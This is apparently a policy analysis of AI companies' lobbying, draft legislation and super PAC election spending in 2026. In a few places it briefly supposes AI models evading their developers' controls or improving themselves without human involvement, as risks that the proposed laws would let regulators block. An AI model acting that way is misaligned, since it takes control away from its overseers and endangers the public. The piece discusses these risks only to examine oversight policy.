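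Reverse federalism avoids the gap that the moratorium would have created, because the state laws stay in force until Congress replaces them. A lot depends on which state's law Congress uses as the model. New York matched California by weakening its own bill, while Illinois went further than both by requiring audits. If Congress adopted only what all three laws share and preempted the rest, Illinois would lose its audits, possibly before the first one in 2028. OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 is some reason to think it would accept audits nationally, but the test would still apply to whatever federal text it supported.

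### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic is a harder case because it supported state laws and then drafted a federal bill that would override them. In June 2026 it published a federal framework calling for mandatory independent testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that preemption "should be surgical", leaving states free to regulate anything outside the safety functions that a federal law covers. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the company also told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

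In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarizes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would assess each developer periodically and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

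To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model.

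Parts of this draft were stronger than the state laws. SB 53 requires no outside evaluation and gives California no power to approve or refuse a release. But the draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Encode's Nathan Calvin concluded that it "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to restrict a frontier model. Whether he is right depends on what state courts would have done under ordinary law, which nobody has tested. The clearer failure is that only a new act of Congress could have made the rules in Anthropic's draft stricter, even though Anthropic itself says AI is advancing very fast.

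Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He also said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language at policymakers' request and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, did not accept this explanation. He argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that people read a circulated bill as what its author is asking for, so a weak one becomes the anchor for negotiations.

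Amodei's December post goes further than Cimino's explanation. He admitted that the text was too broad on preemption and that Anthropic should not have packaged it to look like a complete bill, and said he had not read it himself. He denied that Anthropic had ever asked in private for anything different from what it proposed in public. That is true of most of the draft, which followed the June framework, but it is hard to reconcile with his admission about preemption, because the passage he called too broad is where the private text went beyond the public promise to be "surgical". He now says that federal law should serve mainly as a floor, which is a clearer commitment than Anthropic made in June.

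The draft also does not meet the demand for disclosure. The public knew about the framework, but learned about the court procedure and the limits on states only because somebody leaked the text.

### The proposals of November 30

Amodei published a new legislative plan on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development altogether but says that developers need to slow down enough to build it safely. He sets out five principles for a law:

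- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
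- A waiting period would prevent a much more capable model from immediately helping to build its successor. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) says the waiting period would last 60 to 90 days. Amodei wanted decisions to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process", which he said would avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton). In his December post he defended court review on similar grounds. He argued that an agency with unlimited power over releases can approve a model carelessly, while one that must justify its decisions to a court has to investigate properly, so a rule that sounds lenient may prove stricter. This is plausible,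 but it does not justify the October draft, because Congress can require an agency to give reasons without telling the court to ignore the agency's judgment or to weigh only the harms of acting.

The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. The OpenAI piece presents this as a starting point for shared safety standards.

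Downes dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh on the second principle, which could stop a developer that failed to show its safeguards worked. But "evolving limits" commits OpenAI to very little until someone sets the first limit and decides who may change it. Amodei's plan is easier to hold him to, because a reader can check whether a bill contains embedded evaluators or a waiting period.

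Executives at other companies made even broader statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". Almost no vote or lobbying position on a real bill would contradict either statement.

### Three bills and the companies' positions

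All three proposals now in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
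| Control over releases | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Government can require them |

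The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Maloy's support makes it the only bipartisan proposal of the three. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

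Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to Anthropic's stated principles, since it covers embedded evaluators, blocking powers, recursive self-improvement and pace. Amodei named none of the bills in his December post. He said Anthropic would support state and federal bills or propose amendments according to how well they fit his principles, and that people would soon see it do so. Critics can therefore judge Anthropic's lobbying by those principles. Anthropic could fairly object to the SAFE AI Act's liability clause, which his five principles do not cover, or ask for more procedure before the Commerce Secretary blocks a model. If it worked against the bill because of the limits on pace, it would be opposing its own plan.

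The MONITOR Act is a good test for OpenAI because it would create a licensing system, and Altman suggested licensing powerful models when he testified to the Senate in 2023. His November proposal also implies that a developer should not pass a capability threshold without proving its safeguards, and requiring approval before release is an obvious way to enforce that. OpenAI could still prefer the SAFE AI Act, whose limits on the growth of capabilities are closer to the first of its two principles. Supporting only the FRONTIER Act because it requires less would be much harder to reconcile with these statements.

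The public calls from Google, Microsoft and xAI are too general to show which bill they would accept. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Hassabis both backed the direction of Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, but they could still oppose every bill that moves in that direction. Meta has committed to even less on this subject, and its past support for preemption conflicts with all three bills. In their lobbying reports for the last quarter of 2026, due in January, the companies may name these bills but don't have to give a position on them.

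### Is consistent lobbying for regulation a bid for advantage?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was asking for rules its smaller competitors could not afford. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that the costs are fixed, so a large developer can bear them, particularly if it sells only one family of models. He wrote that such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

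Safety rules can favor large AI companies over small ones. If evaluators, reports and security reviews cost every developer $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million. A small company may sell itself to a rival or never enter the market. Large firms can also persuade legislators to write their existing practices into law, so that only competitors have to change, and they can lend an understaffed regulator experts who then shape its decisions. A limit on the industry's pace might also preserve the current ranking of companies, because a newcomer could not jump ahead.

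How far this applies to Anthropic depends on whom the rules cover. According to Quartz (2026), its June framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations whose developers earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup earning $100 million would normally pay nothing, nor would most businesses that adapt a model for their own use. Sacks's argument is stronger for a company just over the threshold, which would bear the full cost while competing with much larger firms. It would also be stronger if legislators later lowered the threshold, which they might want to do for safety reasons, since small models that anyone can download and modify carry their own risks.

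Part of Amodei's plan works against the leading companies. A waiting period would most hold back the company with the strongest model, because that company gains the most from using that model to build the next one. Stanton reports that Anthropic, without any law requiring it, has already adopted a 14-day waiting period and postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These steps are evidence of sincerity, though 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants Congress to require.

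Sacks had asked in September why the companies needed Washington's permission to slow down, an argument that Bolt (2026) took up in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Amodei answers that a single company that refuses to slow down can put the public at risk, so only a law will work. This is a sound argument if the danger is as large as he thinks. But a company would lobby to bind its rivals whether it feared a reckless competitor or only wanted to hold them back. Its motive has to be judged from the details of its proposals, such as whether they exempt small firms and whether they would burden the company itself.

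Amodei wrote in December that he had read public choice economics, which studies how self-interest shapes government, while working on SB 1047. He concluded that regulatory capture exists in some industries but that the way critics apply it to AI makes almost no sense. The post does not explain why. He argued more persuasively that training and releasing models helps Anthropic foresee how a rule will work in practice, and he acknowledged that the company has biases. Most industries that lobby have both practical experience and biases, so legislators listen to companies but also look for experts whom the companies do not pay.

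Lobbying alignment cannot settle this dispute, because a company can say the same thing in public and in private and still be wrong. If a developer openly campaigned for a $20 million audit of every AI model, however small, and its lobbyists asked for exactly that, its lobbying would match its statements, but the law would still be bad. Anthropic's October draft is a milder, real example. Apart from preemption, it largely followed the framework Anthropic had published four months earlier, and many safety advocates still thought it was bad policy. Sacks has been consistent too. In September he said it was up to developers to make their technology safe, as CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports, and in November he opposed a law that would require them to do so. He and Amodei cannot both be right about whether the country needs that law.

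## Super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections

The Congress that takes office in January will decide what happens to the three federal bills, and AI companies, investors and executives spent heavily to influence who was elected to it. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats before the November 3, 2026 elections. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, compiled that total from filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). About $50.2 million of it helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Gil (2026), in *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*, cites a total of $72.3 million from Transformer's tracker. The totals probably differ because the two trackers count different committees as AI groups.

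Donors gave much more than the committees spent on these races. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants tighter campaign finance law, counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors by late September. That total includes donations to nonprofits, and some of the money went to state races or administration, or was saved.

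### The committees and their donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised funding. Its leaders are Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Democratic politicians, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant. It said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, as well as politicians who support those policies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws*). It backs candidates of both parties who favor one national set of AI rules.

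The Leading the Future network has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, according to FEC filings examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Smaller backers include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity. Leading the Future passes most of its money to other super PACs. It gave $20 million to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans. It also paid for a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida (WYSU, 2026).

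Published figures for the network's funds are inconsistent. If it had received $125 million and paid out the $52 million that Koltai found, it should have had about $73 million left, but in October it reported $34 million in cash across its committees. At least one of these figures must cover a different period or set of committees.

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that does not have to name its donors. In November 2025 it announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI law.

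Meta runs its own committees and concentrates on state elections, because states have passed most of the laws it objects to. In 2025 it set up Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California and the American Technology Excellence Project, which support state candidates of either party who favor lighter rules. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. Meta itself is the donor, so this money clearly counts as the company's.

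Public First was set up to oppose Leading the Future. Its central body is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. The group said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Anthropic is its largest known donor, and Carson said employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also given money. Public First Action funds three super PACs. It has given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC.

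Guardrails Alliance is a smaller super PAC that describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. Its largest reported expense in a single November race was $612,000 to oppose a Republican in North Carolina.

The two main networks disagree less than their advertising fight suggests. Both say they support some safeguards, and both want to protect children online. They differ mainly on federal preemption of state laws. Vlasto told CNBC that his group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" but denied that it opposes state laws. Public First has fought attempts to override those laws, yet Carson accepts preemption as part of a "comprehensive federal approach". Both sides could therefore support a federal law that replaced state rules if they agreed on how strict it had to be.

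### The model taken from crypto

Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its largest donors. Crypto committees spent about $130 million in 2024, including $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, where they opposed Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who wanted strict rules for crypto. Brown lost, and Fairshake took credit.

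A committee of this kind raises far more than it needs for any one race and makes the sum public. It spends heavily against a few politicians who support rules it dislikes, with ads on whatever subject is most likely to hurt them. It also gives smaller amounts to many candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns some goodwill and raises its win rate. Other legislators see the result and may decide sponsoring a bill is not worth the risk.

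With $100 million, Leading the Future could afford about twelve campaigns costing $8 million each, far too few to threaten every member of Congress. But if one campaign frightens fifty legislators, the committee doesn't have to pay for forty-nine more. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, one of the associations that opposed the RAISE Act, said such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future's message is that legislators who regulate AI without the industry's input will become targets. Public First's message is that legislators who lead on regulation can count on support.

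Crypto companies got much of what they wanted after the 2024 election. Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital coins whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar, and made progress on a wider crypto bill. It is hard to say how much of this came from fear of Fairshake, because the election also gave Republicans control of the White House and Congress, and Donald Trump had campaigned as a supporter of crypto.

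Fairshake's win rate is also a poor guide to its power. It said it had backed winners in 86 of the 93 races it entered in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was already the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Crypto committees spent $64 million trying to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Legislators now have less reason to fear such committees, and Leading the Future was relying on that fear.

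### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first major target. Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. The district votes heavily for Democrats, so the June 23 Democratic primary would in practice decide the seat.

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, more than two fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Stan and Rogelberg give higher totals. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg reports $8 million against him and $19 million for him, with the latter figure including other committees that favor regulation. In all three counts, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by at least three to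 two.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, who won 39% of the vote. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he also supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future therefore did not get a congressman who opposed the act. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

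The attacks probably did not decide the race. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had given $10 million to support him. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is not neutral, since Encode campaigns for laws like the RAISE Act. He also leaves out the millions that Public First and others spent on Bores, which could explain the rise just as well. But they might not have spent so much if Leading the Future had not attacked him, so the attacks may have helped him indirectly.

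When Axios asked Vlasto about the result, he said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, but now says it supports the law. According to CNBC, the group opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. It came to support the law after Governor Hochul had weakened its reporting duties and penalties. Those positions are consistent, but defeating Bores could no longer change the law, because the governor had signed the final amendments in March, almost three months before the primary. His defeat would mainly have warned other legislators or kept a determined advocate of regulation out of Congress.

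The timing is also awkward for OpenAI. In May it endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits, unlike the final RAISE Act. A month later, a committee partly funded by its president, Greg Brockman, was spending millions to oppose the sponsor of the milder RAISE Act. Brockman donated personally, not on the company's behalf, but his donations still caused a dispute among OpenAI's staff.

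The campaign against Bores did not clearly deter legislators in other states. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop his AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won his primary. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in May, while the attacks on Bores were under way, even though Illinois was one of the four states where Leading the Future had said it would start work. Illinois is weak evidence, however, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

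### Safe seats in the primaries

Outside New York, the candidates each network supported almost always won their primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois, had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

These records are weak evidence of influence, because the networks mostly chose candidates who were likely to win. Kovacevich pointed out that AI committees usually support incumbents, who rarely lose. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that it helped him win the nomination. Gober may have needed that help, but we can't tell from the result alone. The industry did worse where it spent large sums on open contests. AI and crypto groups together spent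 nearly $20 million on the Illinois primaries in March and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

Spending on a candidate who is already likely to win can still gain a donor influence. Matt Sledge, a reporter at The Intercept, suggested in *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the aim may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. A member in a safe seat may also stay for decades and end up chairing a committee, and a few hundred thousand dollars is a small price for that influence if the member remembers the favor.

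### The general election

The networks then cut back. Leading the Future had $31 million on hand in July, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might still be ahead. But by October 26 the group had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, and Public First $1.1 million. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left.

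Democrats won both chambers. The table lists some of the races in which AI committees spent money at some stage. It draws mainly on *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that ran an ad in Kansas promoting AI and warning that left-wing politicians would regulate it.

| Race | AI committees' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
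| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
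| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

Most of the Republicans whom either side supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Sataua (2026) notes in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that the committees had spent most of their money before November. Crypto and AI committees put $74.7 million into losing campaigns, but most of that was crypto money, because the Ohio Senate race alone accounts for $64 million of it.

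Neither these losses nor the wins in safe seats prove that AI money affected the results. Alliance for a Better Future backed Republicans in a year when they lost across the country, including many whom no AI group had supported. Measuring the effect would require comparing candidates in similar districts who did and did not receive AI money, and there were too few competitive races for that.

Some evidence suggests that AI money became a liability. Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. In a Data for Progress poll of over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, about three quarters said that learning an AI super PAC backed a candidate would make them less likely to support that candidate. However, Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll, and people often overstate how much a single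 fact would change their vote. Most voters also never learn which super PACs support a candidate unless an opponent tells them. In a Blue Rose Research survey, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks the companies pulled back because they underestimated how much the public dislikes data centers and AI's threat to jobs. His explanation fits the timing, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future may have wanted mainly to help candidates who were already likely to win, or to save money for later fights over legislation.

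The better test will come when Congress votes on the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills. If the members whom Leading the Future supported resist licensing and blocking powers more than colleagues of the same party from similar districts, the spending may have influenced them. That comparison would need care, because the group chose candidates who already agreed with it. Deterrence is harder to detect, because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced. The evidence so far points against deterrence, since Leading the Future wanted federal law to override stronger state laws and none of the three bills would do so.

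### Hidden vendors, donors and messages

Leading the Future's two main affiliates paid most of their expenses through newly created companies in Delaware. American Mission has reported paying Summit Ridge Media Group $17.4 million since December 2025, and Think Big has reported paying Lantern Production Consultants $21.3 million. The payments covered advertising, production and consulting. The Intercept found them in FEC records, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). Paying through these companies hides who ultimately received the committees' money but does not hide the donors.

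Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about this in May. It argued that a committee must disclose which consultants, pollsters and advertisers it pays, and that paying them through a company created to pass the money on defeats that rule. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the group, said the vendors may not want the public to know they work for American Mission and Think Big. A consultant who also works for Democratic candidates might well want to hide a contract with an AI super PAC.

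Leading the Future has said that its tactics are legal. One possible defense is that committees often hire an agency that pays its own subcontractors, and committees do not normally have to list every subcontractor. The outcome would depend on whether Summit Ridge and Lantern do real work or only forward payments. Nobody will decide this for now, because the FEC lacks the quorum to act on complaints.

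Donors' identities matter more to voters than vendors' names, but vendor records would let outsiders check whether a super PAC shares consultants with a candidate's campaign, which can be a sign of illegal coordination. They would also show whether the money paid for ordinary advertising or something less visible.

Wired has reported that Build American AI paid social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about competition from China. Television ads have to name their sponsors, but federal election rules do not clearly require influencers to tell followers that a political group paid for a post. Anonymous accounts are even harder to trace. If a committee hired a firm to run them, its FEC report would list only the firm, and if it paid the firm through a company like Lantern, the report would not list the firm either.

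Even ads that name their sponsors often do not reveal the issue behind them. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded an ad praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another praising Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Public First similarly funded ads in Texas for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred that took different positions on Trump. Such ads are legal, and a group has little reason to talk about an issue that few voters rank highly. But voters who saw both of a group's ads would not guess that the same AI investors had paid for them, or what those investors wanted.

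### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic announced the gifts, which the law did not require it to do. In February it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while groups opposed to regulation received "vast resources". The gifts are consistent with its stated safety position, since Public First Action opposes federal efforts to block state laws without adequate federal safeguards.

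Anthropic also barred Public First Action from spending the money on elections. A spokesman told CNBC that the first gift was restricted to educating the public about AI policy. Reports that Anthropic had paid for candidates' campaigns were therefore not literally true.

Public First Action could easily have met this condition. According to the filings Koltai examined, it had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs. By the end of June it had raised $80 million, only $20 million of it from Anthropic, so the $60 million from other donors was more than enough to pay for the election work.

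The condition may not limit election spending, however, because Anthropic's gift can replace other donors' money. Suppose Public First Action had $60 million from other donors and planned to spend half on education and half on elections. When Anthropic gives $20 million for education, the group can move $20 million of the other donors' money from education to elections. It still spends $30 million on education, but its election budget rises from $30 million to $50 million without any of Anthropic's gift being spent on a candidate. The condition limits election spending only if the group would otherwise have spent less on education than Anthropic gave it. Outsiders can't check this without a budget that separates education spending from election spending.

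The word "education" also leaves room for disagreement. An ad that thanks a senator for an AI bill a few months before an election, but doesn't ask anyone to vote, could count as education about policy. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the terms of its gifts and requiring Public First Action to report how it spent the money.

Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC network, where no such condition applies. His gift is much smaller than the $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future in 2025, but in both cases a company leader used his own money to fund election campaigns. If critics treat Brockman's gifts as evidence about OpenAI, they should treat Amodei's as evidence about Anthropic. The important difference is that Amodei's gift supports a policy his company openly endorses, while Brockman's supported attacks on a legislator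 whose law resembles ones that OpenAI has endorsed.

Neither network is consistently more open than the other:

| Question | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the money? | Public for the super PACs, but not for Build American AI | Public for gifts made directly to the super PACs, but not for gifts to Public First Action unless the donor announces them |
| Which affiliates received it? | Public | Public for transfers to the super PACs |
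| Who made the ads and polls? | Largely hidden behind two Delaware companies | The super PACs must itemize payments under the same FEC rules |
| Do the ads mention AI? | Often not | Often not |
| What role did the linked AI company play? | OpenAI's president is a major donor | Anthropic announced its gifts and the condition on them |

Leading the Future is more transparent about its donors than Public First Action. Think Big's filings list Leading the Future as a donor, and Leading the Future's filings list Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. A similar search for Jobs and Democracy's donors leads only to Public First Action. Without Anthropic's announcement, the public might not know that an AI developer had given $40 million to the group. Its other donors, who gave about $60 million by June, remain mostly unknown, and some of them could also have a commercial interest in AI rules. Public First's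 spokesman complained in October that Leading the Future was "going dark", but his own network had kept most of its donors' names private from the start.

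## OpenAI's staff and the political giving of its president

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna were among the first large donors to the super PAC Leading the Future. OpenAI says it has never given the group anything. Some of its staff still saw the couple's gift as a company problem, and in 2026 they complained to their managers and then donated to a rival super PAC in protest. Brockman eventually cancelled half of his promised donation. How much responsibility OpenAI bears depends on whether an executive's personal gift counts as the company's lobbying.

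### From pledge to withdrawal

Leading the Future said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first half, $12.5 million each, in 2025. In February 2026 the group told the New York Times that the second half would come by the end of March, but it did not come then or in the following three months, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The couple also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Some reports therefore say the Brockmans gave $50 million to the two groups, which is easy to confuse with the $50 million they promised to Leading the Future alone.

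In May, OpenAI staff pressed Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, to clarify its relationship with Leading the Future. Brockman said in an interview that month that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. On May 28 he publicly denied that OpenAI was funding the group and said the money came from him and his wife.

OpenAI made the same point in a statement on June 1: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the statement to employees that day. OpenAI said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations", and that it would be open about any change in its approach. It also criticized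 astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one. Days later Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, told Transformer that staff could now show the statement to congressional aides.

Brockman told staff about the money in an internal Slack message on June 11, ten days after the statement. He wrote that he felt terrible that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and distracted people there, and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes another line, in which Brockman said he had been thinking about "how to turn the ship on it". That could mean changing the group's direction or only limiting the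 damage to OpenAI.

The public did not learn of this until the New York Times reported it on September 30. In mid-July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) still described the $25 million as half of a $50 million commitment. The delay matters because a super PAC can frighten legislators with money that donors have only promised. By not publicly correcting the pledge, Brockman let the group keep some of that effect for almost four months, whether or not he meant to.

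*OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report of October 21, describes Leading the Future as backed by a $25 million donation from the Brockmans. This is their 2025 payment, not a sign that Brockman had changed his mind again, and the article also mentions that they backed out of the second payment. Rozen's criticism does not depend on a new gift. Brockman had recently signed a voluntary safety agreement with the Trump administration that commits companies to work with independent auditors, while the group he had funded was supporting candidates such as Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI. A person can consistently favor both audits and preemption, but Barr's position does not ensure that Congress would require the audits.

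### Staff gifts to Guardrails Alliance

The super PAC Guardrails Alliance launched in June with backing from tech workers and unions (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By mid-July, seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000. Nearly all of this, $200,000, came from the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. The researchers Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe told Wired that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

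Seven donors can't show what OpenAI's staff as a whole thought, but wider donation records show a similar pattern. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, found that OpenAI's top-donating employees had supported Alex Bores and groups that favor regulation, and that none had followed Brockman's lead. People who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Scott Wiener and a third candidate, Manny Rutinel.

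The gifts to Guardrails Alliance came to less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given Leading the Future, so they could do little to offset it. They may have mattered more as a sign of the donors' concern. Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, told Fearn that the people who best understood the technology's risks were worried that "we aren't on track to get this right". As an advocate of AI safety laws, Revanur had an interest in reading the gifts that way, but some of the donors do study those risks for a living.

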